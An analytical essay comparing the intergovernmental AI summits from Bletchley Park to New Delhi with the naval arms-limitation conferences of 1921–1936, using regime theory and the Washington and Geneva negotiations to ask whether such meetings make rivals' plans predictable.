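# The AI summits compared with the naval conferences of 1921–1936

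## What were the naval conferences, and what are the AI summits?

The naval conferences were four meetings at which the main naval powers tried to agree on limits to their fleets. They were held in Washington in 1921–22, Geneva in 1927, and London in 1930 and 1935–36. The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on advanced artificial intelligence. The first was held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and later ones were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

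In both series, rival governments met repeatedly to discuss what they were competing over. Whether these meetings do any good is an open question. They may teach each state what to expect of the others, or they may mostly display quarrels that would exist anyway.

### Why the governments met

In 1918 a battleship was the most expensive weapon a government could buy and one of the hardest to hide, so fleets served as a public measure of power. They were also ruinously expensive to keep up, because a battleship took years to build and a newer foreign ship could make it obsolete soon after it entered service. Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy, but its big ships were ageing while the United States and Japan were building new ones fast. According to a history by the U.S. Navy, President Warren Harding saw political capital in arms limitation, and public dislike of military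 spending made Britain, France and Italy open to a conference as well. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an entry in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, explains that the hosts in Washington also wanted a new political order in the Asia-Pacific, which is why nine states came although only five of them bargained over warships.

Governments met in 2023 because they were worried about AI, not because of its cost. A few companies were building what officials had begun to call frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and governments had few ways to check what those systems could do. Britain convened the Bletchley meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", in the words of the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*,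 an analysis from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, attributes the initiative to the dangers that people would misuse AI, for example to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of it. International statements of AI principles already existed, including one agreed in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. But the Global Partnership on AI, another earlier forum, had left out China. At Bletchley, both the United States and China joined the agreement, as the UK government (2023) announced on the first day.

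### The eight meetings

| Meeting | Date | Host | States | Outcome | Who stayed out or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12 November 1921 – 6 February 1922 | United States | 9, of which 5 signed the naval treaty | Treaty | Germany and Soviet Russia had no invitation |
| Geneva | 20 June – 4 August 1927 | Called by the United States, in Switzerland | 3 | None | France and Italy declined to take part |
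| London | 21 January – 22 April 1930 | Britain | 5 | Treaty | France and Italy refused the part limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| London | 9 December 1935 – 25 March 1936 | Britain | 5, of which 3 signed | Treaty | Japan walked out in January 1936; Italy did not sign |
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | 28 and the European Union | Declaration | None of those attending |
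| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 and the European Union signed the widest text | Declarations | China did not sign |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Over 100 took part, about 60 signed | Declaration, under the name "statement" | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi | 19–20 February 2026 | India | About 118 took part, 90 endorsed | Declaration | None of the leading AI states |

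The naval figures count Britain and its dominions as one. The figures for the last two summits vary because the press counted on different days and in different ways. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day of signing. Climate Action, an organiser of environmental events, gave 61 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64 signatories. For New Delhi, Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations. Three more had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural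 fund. The figure of 118 participating countries comes from The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

The number of signatories can rise like this because a late signature requires nothing of the earlier signatories. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, as IDSA notes. The Washington treaty allotted tonnage to each party by name, so a sixth navy would have needed its own allotment and could not have joined as easily.

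The naval conferences dealt with weapons, whereas the AI summits excluded military AI, the closest counterpart to battleships, from the start. A note in the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the earlier summits.

### Ships, systems and signatures

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the period and the main object of the Washington limits. Cruisers were smaller and faster, and navies used them to scout and to protect or attack trade. "Heavy" cruisers carried 8-inch guns, and "light" cruisers carried guns of about 6 inches. Delegates measured ships and whole fleets by tonnage, or weight, and agreed on a "standard displacement" so that every navy would weigh ships the same way. This was the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for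 sea, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A ratio was the agreed proportion between fleets, such as the 5:5:3 that the Washington treaty set for American, British and Japanese capital ships.

Parity means equality between two fleets, which is much harder to define than it sounds. Suppose one navy has ten cruisers of 10,000 tons each and another has twenty of 5,000 tons each. Both have 100,000 tons of cruisers, but the second navy can watch twice as many places at once, while the first would probably win any fight between single ships. An admiral on each side could sincerely conclude that the other side was ahead.

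The vocabulary of AI is even looser. A system belongs to the frontier only until better ones overtake it, so any agreement about "frontier AI" covers a changing set of systems. The Washington treaty, by contrast, limited battleships to 35,000 tons, a measure that stayed the same as newer ships were built. AI institutes, the first of which were called "AI safety institutes", are government bodies that test advanced AI systems. Britain announced at Bletchley that it would turn an existing taskforce into one, and at Seoul ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network, as IDSA recounts.

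A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, whereas a declaration only records what governments intend or believe, so a government that later ignores it breaks no law. The Washington treaty capped capital ships at 35,000 tons, a limit that anyone with the plans could check. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which nobody can measure. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

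The approval procedures differed in the same way. The five naval powers signed their treaty at Washington in February 1922 and exchanged ratifications eighteen months later, in August 1923. European Union governments opened a written procedure for the Paris statement on 5 February 2025 and finished it the next evening. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) lists the document as an "NBI", Brussels shorthand for a non-binding instrument.

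Whether an agreement is a treaty or a declaration matters, but it doesn't determine whether the agreement changes what states expect. Japan legally left the naval treaties by giving notice, and a government can learn something new about a rival from a declaration. The effect on expectations therefore needs its own definition.

### Shared expectations

The usual starting point is American political scientists' work on "international regimes" from around 1980. Stephen Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in a given area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific instructions, and procedures are the accepted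 ways of making joint decisions. In the naval case, one might say the principle was that unlimited building endangers everyone, the norm was that no party should seek to overturn the balance, the rule was the 35,000-ton limit, and the procedure was to hold another conference in a few years' time.

For Krasner, a regime has to be more than a temporary bargain that shifts whenever power or interests shift. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on the Korean War, in which both sides held back from certain attacks, such as bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis would not call that a regime, because the restraint rested on short-term calculation and ended when the calculation changed. By this standard, calling the AI summits a regime would be generous, since they have produced many principles but hardly any rules.

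The comparison therefore needs a more modest concept, and the useful part of Krasner's definition is the convergence of expectations. Expectations are shared when several states hold the same beliefs about what each will and will not do, and each knows that the others hold them. To see why that knowledge matters, suppose Britain privately believes Japan will stop building at a certain limit, but Japan doesn't know that Britain believes this. Japan may then expect Britain to build out of fear, and build first. Both governments would have been calmer if each had known what the other believed.

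### Two answers

Robert Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, takes a hopeful view, comparing regimes to contracts between parties who expect to deal with each other for a long time. Their most important function, he argues, is "to establish stable mutual expectations about others' patterns of behavior" and to build working relationships that let the parties adapt when things change. Keohane thinks regimes matter even though governments often bend or break the rules and enforcement is rarely automatic. A broken rule or a failed session is therefore weak evidence against meetings, so long as the parties still know roughly what to expect from each other.

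Sceptics argue that power and interest determine what states do, and that the meetings merely reflect them. Susan Strange, whom Krasner quotes at length, held that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" once bargaining power or the perception of national interest changes. Krasner thought this was probably the most common view among scholars of international relations at the time. On this view, a conference can usefully show the state of relations between governments but does nothing to improve them. It might even do harm if it forces governments to refuse in public what they could have avoided in private. Keohane's own article contains a hint of this where he cites Donald Puchala's observation that attempts to enforce European Economic Community regulations opened up political divisions at every level.

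The two camps have argued about this for decades. In reply to the realist John Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would put resources into international institutions that had no significance. The question is fair, but spending shows only that governments want the meetings, and they may want them for other reasons, such as the prestige a host can gain. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes a New Delhi lined with posters of the Indian prime minister. Kenneth Waltz, whose 2000 answer appears in The National Interest's *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, thought Keohane and Martin had in effect conceded the point by accepting that institutions depend on "the realities of power and interest".

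Whether a meeting can help depends on what kind of contest the states are in. In what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma, two navies would both rather stop than both build, but each does best if it builds while the other stops. A meeting can help here because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If instead each state cares only about its lead over the other, one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to agree on. Krasner says that regimes cannot be relevant in this second situation, and he reports Jervis's finding that they are scarce in security matters, which come closer to it than most economic questions do. It is uncertain whether AI also comes close to it, but Chatham House describes American and Chinese laboratories as "intent on maintaining an advantage", which suggests that it might. In the same comment, Chatham House credits every summit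 with some progress, but finds the results non-binding, the meetings overcrowded and any global agreement hopeless without Washington and Beijing.

### Three tests

Three questions can be put to every meeting in the table:

1. Did the states' stated positions, or their conduct, move closer together?
2. Did the important states stay?
3. Did each state learn more about what the others planned to do?

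Governments' positions should be judged more by their conduct than by their words. The United States refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It could have changed its mind, or it could have waited for a text that committed it to less.

It matters whether countries stay in an arrangement because some of them can ruin it for the rest. For the navies, these were mainly the United States, Britain and Japan, and for AI they are the United States and China. Ninety endorsements would do little to make up for the absence of either.

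Plans are the most concrete of the three, at least for ships, because a government could disclose tonnage, numbers and building dates. The AI equivalent would be something like test results, or notice of what a country's companies are about to train. A state may not like what it learns. For example, a delegation that explains exactly why it is leaving does badly on the second question but rather well on the third.

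Good marks on all three would not prove that the meetings caused the change. Governments tend to hold conferences when they are already close to agreement, so a change that follows a meeting may have been coming anyway. Timing offers some evidence of whether the meetings mattered. Keohane points out that regimes often change later than the distribution of power beneath them. If restraint outlives the interests that produced it, the meetings probably added something. If it ends as soon as one government's interests change, Strange's argument is stronger.

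## How did the Washington Conference make rival navies' plans predictable?

At the opening session of the Washington Conference, on 12 November 1921, President Harding gave a speech of welcome, and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan destroy a large part of their battle fleets. Hughes listed the ships. Observers had expected the session to be a formality. The audience included prime ministers, admirals, the entire U.S. Congress and some four hundred journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020).

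### Hughes's offer

Hughes began with his own navy, proposing that the United States give up fifteen capital ships it was building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and scrap fifteen older battleships. The Spectator (1921) put the total at 845,740 tons. His plan, which the Senate printed with the opening speeches in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), also shows what he wanted from Britain and Japan.

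| Country | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not started. After that, no country would lay down a new capital ship for at least ten years, a pause that Hughes called a "naval holiday". He left discussion of the French and Italian fleets until later in the conference because the war had disrupted them.

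The sacrifices were less equal than the tonnages. Britain had already scrapped some of its nineteen older ships and had not begun building its four new ones, while some of the American ships were more than 80 per cent finished.

In his speech, Hughes discussed earlier failures. The Hague peace conference of 1899 had resolved that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable", and its successor in 1907 confirmed the resolution and asked governments to study the question, but governments kept building warships. The Hague resolutions, like the declarations of the AI summits, did not require anyone to give anything up.

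Delegates had to accept the list of ships or say which ones they wanted to keep, since they could not easily answer it with another resolution. The argument therefore moved quickly from whether to disarm to how far. The offer also required a large sacrifice from the country making it, which made it hard to dismiss as a trick. Press Association's *Washington Conference* reported that Baron Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and leading delegate, had told reporters in Honolulu a month before the offer that the most strongly armed nations should take the lead in limiting themselves. Hughes's offer did this, so Katō would have found it awkward to refuse.

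Hughes's decision to speak in public also mattered. Before the conference, British ministers had discussed settling the Pacific questions in private consultations to keep the open sessions short. George Harvey, the American ambassador in London, reported this to Washington but added that "the immense power of world public opinion is beginning to weigh heavily". With four hundred journalists listening, any government that rejected the plan would have had to explain itself to its own taxpayers. Hughes took a risk, since a public refusal is harder to repair than a private one. He also committed the United States, which could hardly withdraw an offer that newspapers around the world were printing.

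### One battleship and a ratio

Much of the bargaining that followed concerned one ship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had put this new Japanese battleship on his list as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, according to the Australian Press Association. The ship was popular in Japan, where schoolchildren had donated money towards it.

The ship's status also affected the ratio, because the Americans had based 5:5:3 on existing strength, including ships under construction, and counted a half-finished ship as half a ship. The Australian Press Association reported that this method put Japan's fleet nearer 50 than 60 per cent of the American or British one, so 60 per cent looked generous. Japan's naval staff wanted 70 per cent, which they considered the minimum for defeating the American fleet.

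Hughes announced a compromise in mid-December, in an official statement carried by Press Association's *Smaller Navies*. Japan would keep the *Mutsu*, and the United States would finish two battleships that were about 90 per cent complete and scrap two older ones. Hughes explained that the difference was small in tonnage but considerable in quality. The *Mutsu* would give Japan two ships designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916, from which navies had learned a lot about how battleships sink. Britain, which had no unfinished ships, could build two new ones and would then scrap four. To make room, the delegates raised the American and British ceilings from 500,000 to 525,000 tons and Japan's from 300,000 to 315,000, which kept the ratio the same.

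The State Department published the treaty text, which gives the final totals, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

| Country | Usual ratio | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.75 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
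| Italy | 1.75 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Each point of the ratio represented 105,000 tons of capital ships, so France and Italy each had a share of 1.67, although historians usually quote 1.75. France had asked for 350,000 tons and resented equality with Italy, but it accepted the lower limit after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines.

The capital-ship totals applied to replacements, so the fleets would reach them only as old ships were replaced. At first Britain kept 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. The treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. A navy could replace a ship only when that ship was twenty years old and, with a few listed exceptions, could not start building replacements until November 1931.

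Leaving fuel out of standard displacement made the totals fairer. A ship built to cross the Pacific needs far more fuel than one built for the Mediterranean, so a navy with long distances to cover would otherwise have used up its tonnage allowance on fuel. The delegates also defined the ton as 2,240 pounds. Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so the common measure applied fully only to new ships.

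The parties also promised to tell each other promptly which ships they were replacing and when they authorised, laid down and completed each new one. They had to report the length, width, draught and standard displacement of every replacement. For most of the ships they were giving up at once, they had six months from the treaty's entry into force to remove the guns, ammunition and range-finders, among other things, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. The treaty provided for no inspectors. A few thousand extra tons in a new ship were easier to hide than a battleship that had not been scrapped, and Italy built cruisers well over their limit around 1930.

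### Working out Japan's fleet for 1936

Suppose that an American planner in 1922 wanted to know how strong Japan's battle fleet could be at the end of 1936. The treaty contained a timetable for each navy, and the online archive ibiblio reproduces the Japanese one. The planner could do the sum on one sheet of paper:

1. Japan starts with ten capital ships, and nothing changes until 1934.
2. It may begin one new ship each year from 1931. Each takes three years to build, so three are ready by the end of 1936.
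3. As they arrive, Japan scraps the *Kongo* in 1934, the *Hiyei* and *Haruna* in 1935 and the *Kirishima* in 1936.
4. Ten plus three minus four leaves nine.

The planner could calculate Japan's tonnage from the list of ships it kept. The six old ships weigh 191,320 tons and the three new ones at most 105,000, for a total of about 296,000 tons, which is within Japan's limit of 315,000. The American and British timetables, which appear in the official British text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), each allow fifteen ships at the end of 1936, so Japan's nine would give a ratio of three to five. By 1942 all nine Japanese ships would be new, and at 35,000 tons each they would use Japan's full allowance.

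A Japanese planner could do the same calculation for the American fleet and know that the Americans had reached the same answer, so the agreement came closer than most to creating shared expectations.

The sum gave only a maximum, and a government could always build less. In 1930 the powers agreed to postpone the replacements, so Japan never built to this timetable. The sum also assumed that Japan would remain a party, while the treaty let any party end it after 1936 by giving two years' notice. A navy that waited until the notice expired and then took three years to build a battleship would need about five years to put its first oversized ship to sea. Rivals could use that time to respond, as long as the departing navy didn't start early in secret.

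### Why the governments could agree

All three governments had financial reasons to accept limits. The U.S. Congress disliked the navy's expansion plans, and Britain was cutting its budget during a recession. In Japan, Katō Tomosaburō believed that his country would lose a building race with the United States because American industry was so much larger. On that view, a ratio of 60 per cent limited the Americans at least as much as Japan. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, argued that Japan needed a bigger fleet at the start because the Americans could outbuild it in wartime. He lost the argument in 1921, though many officers still agreed with him.

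Public opinion added to the budget pressure on governments. Peace groups campaigned for the conference and then for ratification, and no government wanted to be the one defending the cost of battleships.

Japan would have found the ratio much harder to accept without the Pacific settlement. On 13 December 1921 the United States, Britain, France and Japan signed a separate treaty, promising to respect each other's island possessions in the Pacific and to hold a joint conference if disputes arose over them. It replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried Americans because they might have to fight both navies at once. The naval treaty then froze fortifications and bases across much of the western Pacific. The United States could not build new ones in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for several island territories, including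 Formosa, now Taiwan. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, nor did it cover Singapore, which lies just west of the treaty's boundary line.

Battleships need docks and fuel, so the freeze left a fleet weaker when it fought far from its main bases. Fifteen American ships fighting thousands of miles from theirs would lose some of their advantage over nine Japanese ships close to home. Japan's 60 per cent of the American tonnage therefore gave it considerably more than 60 per cent of the power in its own waters. Japan would have had much less reason to accept the ratio if the United States had been free to turn Manila into a major base.

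American codebreakers were also secretly reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, which revealed the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Nations in Conference* reported that on 4 December Katō had consulted Tokyo and was blaming congestion on the Pacific cables for a delay in announcements. Hughes could wait, because he knew that the Japanese government would settle for 60 per cent if he held firm.

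The American codebreaking complicates any claim that the conference taught the powers to understand each other. Hughes knew Japan's position accurately from its telegrams, but Katō did not know that he did. It is hard to say how much the telegrams mattered. Katō already preferred a 60 per cent ratio to a naval race, so Japan might have accepted it anyway, perhaps after a longer quarrel. But the codebreaking did remove the danger that Hughes would misjudge Japan's limit and drive its delegation to leave, a safeguard later negotiators could not count on.

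### What the treaty left open

Hughes had wanted to apply the ratio to the rest of the fleet. His plan allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000. Britain answered that its empire needed more cruisers than anyone else's, and proposed 450,000 tons for itself, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan. The delegates also disagreed about submarines, since Britain wanted to abolish them and France wanted 90,000 tons of them. They eventually abandoned total tonnage limits for all of these ships. To keep anyone from reviving the idea by implication, France declared when it deposited its ratification in 1923 that the ratios could not extend to other types of ship, according to the text from the FCDO.

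The delegates agreed to limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain had suggested these figures, partly to keep its large *Hawkins* class, and the others accepted them with little debate because they suited American and Japanese plans too. But the treaty classed any new warship above either figure, other than a carrier, as a capital ship. A navy that built an 11,000-ton cruiser would therefore use up battleship tonnage, while it could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as its government would pay for. It also had little reason to build smaller ones if its rivals were building to the maximum.

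The Washington treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for cruisers was meant as a maximum but became the standard. The navies began competing in cruisers of that size, and the resulting quarrel dominated the next conference. A planner could calculate Japan's battleship strength for 1936 but not its cruiser strength.

Aircraft escaped even earlier. Hughes's plan set no limit on them, on the grounds that navies could readily adapt commercial types.

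### Did the treaty change what governments did?

There is a good case that the conference mostly ratified cuts that were coming anyway. Congress was unlikely to pay for the whole American programme, and Britain could barely afford to build in response. Part of the tonnage on Hughes's list was already scrap or existed only as designs. In the following years, American naval planners had less trouble adapting to the treaty than to Congress's failure to fund the navy properly. Tight budgets were clearly part of the reason for the cuts. The conference also met when the powers had few serious quarrels with one another, which makes disarmament easier.

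In April 1923, four months before the treaty came into force, the British government gave Parliament a table of what other navies had scrapped, printed in Hansard's *Naval Armaments (Washington Treaty)*. The Americans were already breaking up two capital ships and had dismantled five more for sale. They may have trusted the others to follow, or they may have been glad to be rid of the ships, and this evidence fits either view.

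Japan's case is harder to explain by budgets alone. Japan abandoned fourteen unfinished or projected capital ships and had to rethink its whole strategy for a war with the United States, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Its parliament had authorised this fleet only in 1920. A government that is only short of money might shrink its programme, but it usually delays ships and keeps the plans, and doesn't normally agree to destroy hulls already on the slipway.

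Cruisers offer a rough test of whether the treaty or a lack of money stopped battleship building. The treaty limited the number of battleships but not of cruisers, and the same governments, with the same treasuries and voters, stopped building battleships and raced to build heavy cruisers. If only a lack of money had stopped the battleships, governments would probably have held back on cruisers too. A cruiser cost far less than a battleship, so a poor navy might have chosen cruisers without any treaty. Still, the new ships were so close to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns that the treaty must have shaped what the navies built, even if it did not reduce what they spent.

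Budgets would probably have forced many of the cuts anyway, but separately and at different times. Without a treaty, each government would have had to guess whether a rival's pause was permanent or only the result of a bad year for tax revenue, and a cautious government would have kept some ships under construction. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* similarly treats the conference as a place where states rebuilt the rules and "unspoken assumptions" of their relations after the First World War had wrecked the old ones. For battleships, the timetables made those assumptions explicit and public.

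## Why did the 1927 conference fail on a dispute that the 1930 conference settled?

At Geneva in the summer of 1927, Britain and the United States argued about cruisers for six weeks and failed to agree on a treaty. They took the same dispute to London less than three years later and signed a treaty in the spring of 1930. British trade routes and the distances across the Pacific had not changed, so the two meetings are the closest thing to a repeated experiment that the naval conferences offer. The comparison is rough because much else did change in between.

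### The invitation to Geneva

*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes President Calvin Coolidge as under pressure to build ships he did not want. He had left three cruisers out of his budget, but Congress put the money back, and in February 1927 the navy's supporters there tried to authorise ten more. Heavy cruisers cost about $10 million each, according to Time magazine, which counted fourteen British ones, four Japanese and two American, both unfinished. On 10 February, Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a new conference. The British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had been drafting its own conference proposal, also to save money.

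France and Italy declined to take part in the 1927 conference and sent only observers. They were already discussing general disarmament in a League of Nations commission, and they refused to limit their navies separately from armies and air forces. Italy hinted that it might attend if the United States accepted Italian parity with France as a basis for discussion, but that condition was unlikely to attract France. Their absence made it almost impossible to restrict submarines, on which both relied, and the three remaining powers could not revise the battleship rules without them.

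Hall found no serious negotiation among the three governments between the invitation to Geneva in February 1927 and the opening session on 20 June. Each navy decided alone what it wanted, and its government adopted the result. The conference failed even though three governments should, in principle, find it easier to agree than five. A larger meeting had already failed in 1924, when the League gathered seventeen governments at Rome to extend the Washington limits. It broke up after ten days, with the Soviet Union asking for 400,000 tons of capital ships.

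The Americans expected Britain to accept naval equality, and the British did not know this. Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval negotiator, had visited London in late 1926 and reported that Britain's First Sea Lord, Earl Beatty, agreed to extend the Washington ratios to all types of ship, with a reservation only about Japan's share of cruisers. The Americans also remembered that Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate at Washington, had accepted 450,000 tons for smaller warships, but Balfour had meant only the ships that sailed with the battle fleet, not those that patrolled trade routes. The Admiralty made the misunderstanding worse by keeping its proposals secret until the opening day. Robert Cecil, a British delegate, complained that the Americans arrived "in a rather suspicious frame of mind" as a result.

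Admirals had a lot of influence in the delegations. Britain sent Cecil and William Bridgeman, the minister for the navy, with two admirals, including Lord Jellicoe, the wartime commander of the fleet. Hugh Gibson, the ambassador to Belgium, led the Americans. Fanning (1994) points out in *Peace and Disarmament* that the American naval officers outranked their diplomatic colleagues, who seldom felt able to contradict them. Admiral Saitō Makoto led the Japanese.

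### Seventy cruisers or equal tonnage

Britain wanted 70 cruisers. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, traces the number to a tour of the empire that Jellicoe made in 1919–20. By 1927 the Admiralty had a formula for the number, which Hall reproduces. Every navy would have five cruisers for every three battleships, plus more to protect trade, depending on how much shipping its country had at sea and how far that shipping travelled.

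| Country | Cruisers for the battle fleet | Cruisers for trade routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Japan | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Jellicoe explained the figure of 45 cruisers to the conference. About twelve would be refuelling or under repair at any time, and the rest had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, which left one ship for about every 2,500 miles. Fanning thinks this proved the opposite of what Jellicoe intended, because one cruiser could not protect 2,500 miles of ocean, and neither 70 nor any other likely number would have been enough. Hall adds that submarines had nearly starved Britain in the First World War, and that destroyers had been more useful against them than cruisers.

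The Admiralty also called the 45 an absolute need, one that did not depend on what other navies had. If so, there was nothing to negotiate, because no American promise to build less could lower the number. Yet Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, told the American ambassador that Britain would have to build more if Japan did, so the requirement evidently did depend, at least partly, on other navies.

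The United States wanted the same total tonnage as Britain and the freedom to use it for ships with 8-inch guns. It had few bases abroad, so it preferred large cruisers that could travel a long way. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*, Admiral Jones also argued that equal fleets would not mean equal sea power, because Britain had naval bases all over the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. Converted liners could carry 6-inch guns, so if new American cruisers carried nothing bigger, Britain's merchant fleet would be a reserve of ships with equally large guns.

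Suppose each navy may have 400,000 tons of cruisers, the highest total the Americans would discuss. Each heavy cruiser uses 10,000 tons of that total. Assume also that American light cruisers are 7,500 tons each and British ones are 6,000.

| How a navy uses 400,000 tons | Heavy cruisers | Light cruisers | Ships in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only heavy ships | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| American claim of July 1927 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
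| British preference | 15 | 41 | 56 |

The two navies would be equal in tonnage. Britain would have eleven more ships than the United States but ten fewer with 8-inch guns. An 8-inch shell weighed more than twice as much as a 6-inch shell, so the American fleet would be much stronger in a battle.

Britain would still be fourteen cruisers short of 70. Making up the difference with 6,000-ton ships would bring its total to 480,000 tons. The Admiralty was alarmed because the Americans could use the same tonnage to build 48 heavy cruisers. The Americans disliked the figure because Congress would never pay for that many ships, so they would be entitled to parity but have a smaller fleet.

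### Six weeks of argument

The Americans proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain. The British asked to divide cruisers into two classes, limit the heavy class by the Washington ratio and arm all others with 6-inch guns, but they named no total tonnage. They also wanted smaller battleships, of 28,500 tons with 13.5-inch guns, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site. Japan suggested that everyone keep their fleets at roughly their existing size.

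On 5 July Jones announced that the United States would not go above 400,000 tons before the end of 1936 and claimed 25 heavy cruisers. The next day a British admiral replied with a figure of 70 cruisers. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, told the British ambassador that the tonnages Britain had mentioned, of 462,000 to 596,000, would make his government a "laughing stock". The ambassador then told him that the American delegation had asked for 25 heavy cruisers, which Gibson had not reported. Soon afterwards Gibson denied at a public session that his delegation had meant to claim them.

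At that session Gibson would not discuss the number of ships until the delegates had settled total tonnage, and Bridgeman would not discuss total tonnage until they had agreed to his 70 ships. The British and Japanese then sought a compromise between themselves, and by 17 July they had a plan that gave Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States would have twelve heavy cruisers each and Japan eight, and all other new cruisers would carry 6-inch guns.

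Bridgeman, Cecil and the British admirals at Geneva liked the plan, but Beatty, in London, did not. He told a cabinet committee that the Admiralty would never accept American parity in every type of ship. Winston Churchill, who ran the Treasury, sided with him, and the cabinet called Bridgeman and Cecil home. It then announced that equality with the United States must not become "an immutable principle", which convinced many Americans that Britain had never meant to grant it. The American delegation had meanwhile advised Washington to reject the plan. Gibson's draft telegram had included reasons for making concessions, but Admiral Frank Schofield rewrote it without them.

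Allen Dulles, a young lawyer with the American delegation, made a last attempt at agreement by suggesting that any power that felt threatened by another's shipbuilding could recall the conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty at a year's notice. Cecil wanted to accept this with an amendment on 8-inch guns and threatened to resign if the cabinet refused. Several of Churchill's allies threatened to resign if it agreed, and the cabinet refused on 3 August. The conference closed the next day.

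### After Geneva

Cecil resigned within days. When Churchill publicly rejected "mathematical parity", Cecil told the House of Lords that the statement "bangs, bolts and bars the doors" against agreement with the Americans. According to a press round-up in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, London's *Daily Express* was relieved that Britain again had a free navy, while the *New York Times* thought no effective agreement was possible without France and Italy. The Auckland Star (1927) held the Americans responsible "in spirit and in fact".

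In Washington, the failure helped those who wanted a bigger navy. The chairman of the House naval committee introduced a bill to build 71 ships for about $740 million. After churches and peace groups flooded Congress with letters, the committee cut the bill to fifteen heavy cruisers and one aircraft carrier. Charles Abernathy, a congressman from North Carolina, said he would have voted against new ships if the conference had succeeded. The House passed the smaller bill in March 1928, with a clause inviting the president to call another conference. In its annual assessment that year, the American navy urged its planners to improve their plans for war with Britain, and for war with Britain and Japan together.

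Britain then turned to France, and in July 1928 the two governments agreed to limit only large submarines and cruisers with guns above 6 inches. This would have restricted the cruisers that America wanted while leaving the smaller ones that Britain preferred unlimited. In return, Britain stopped objecting to excluding trained army reservists from any limit on land forces. Britain did not tell the United States about this concession. William Randolph Hearst's newspapers published a leaked French letter about the deal in September, and the American government rejected the deal.

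In the short term, the Geneva conference pushed the British and American positions further apart instead of bringing them closer. Coolidge attacked foreign governments for using disarmament to advance their own interests, and in February 1929 the Senate passed the cruiser bill by 68 votes to 12.

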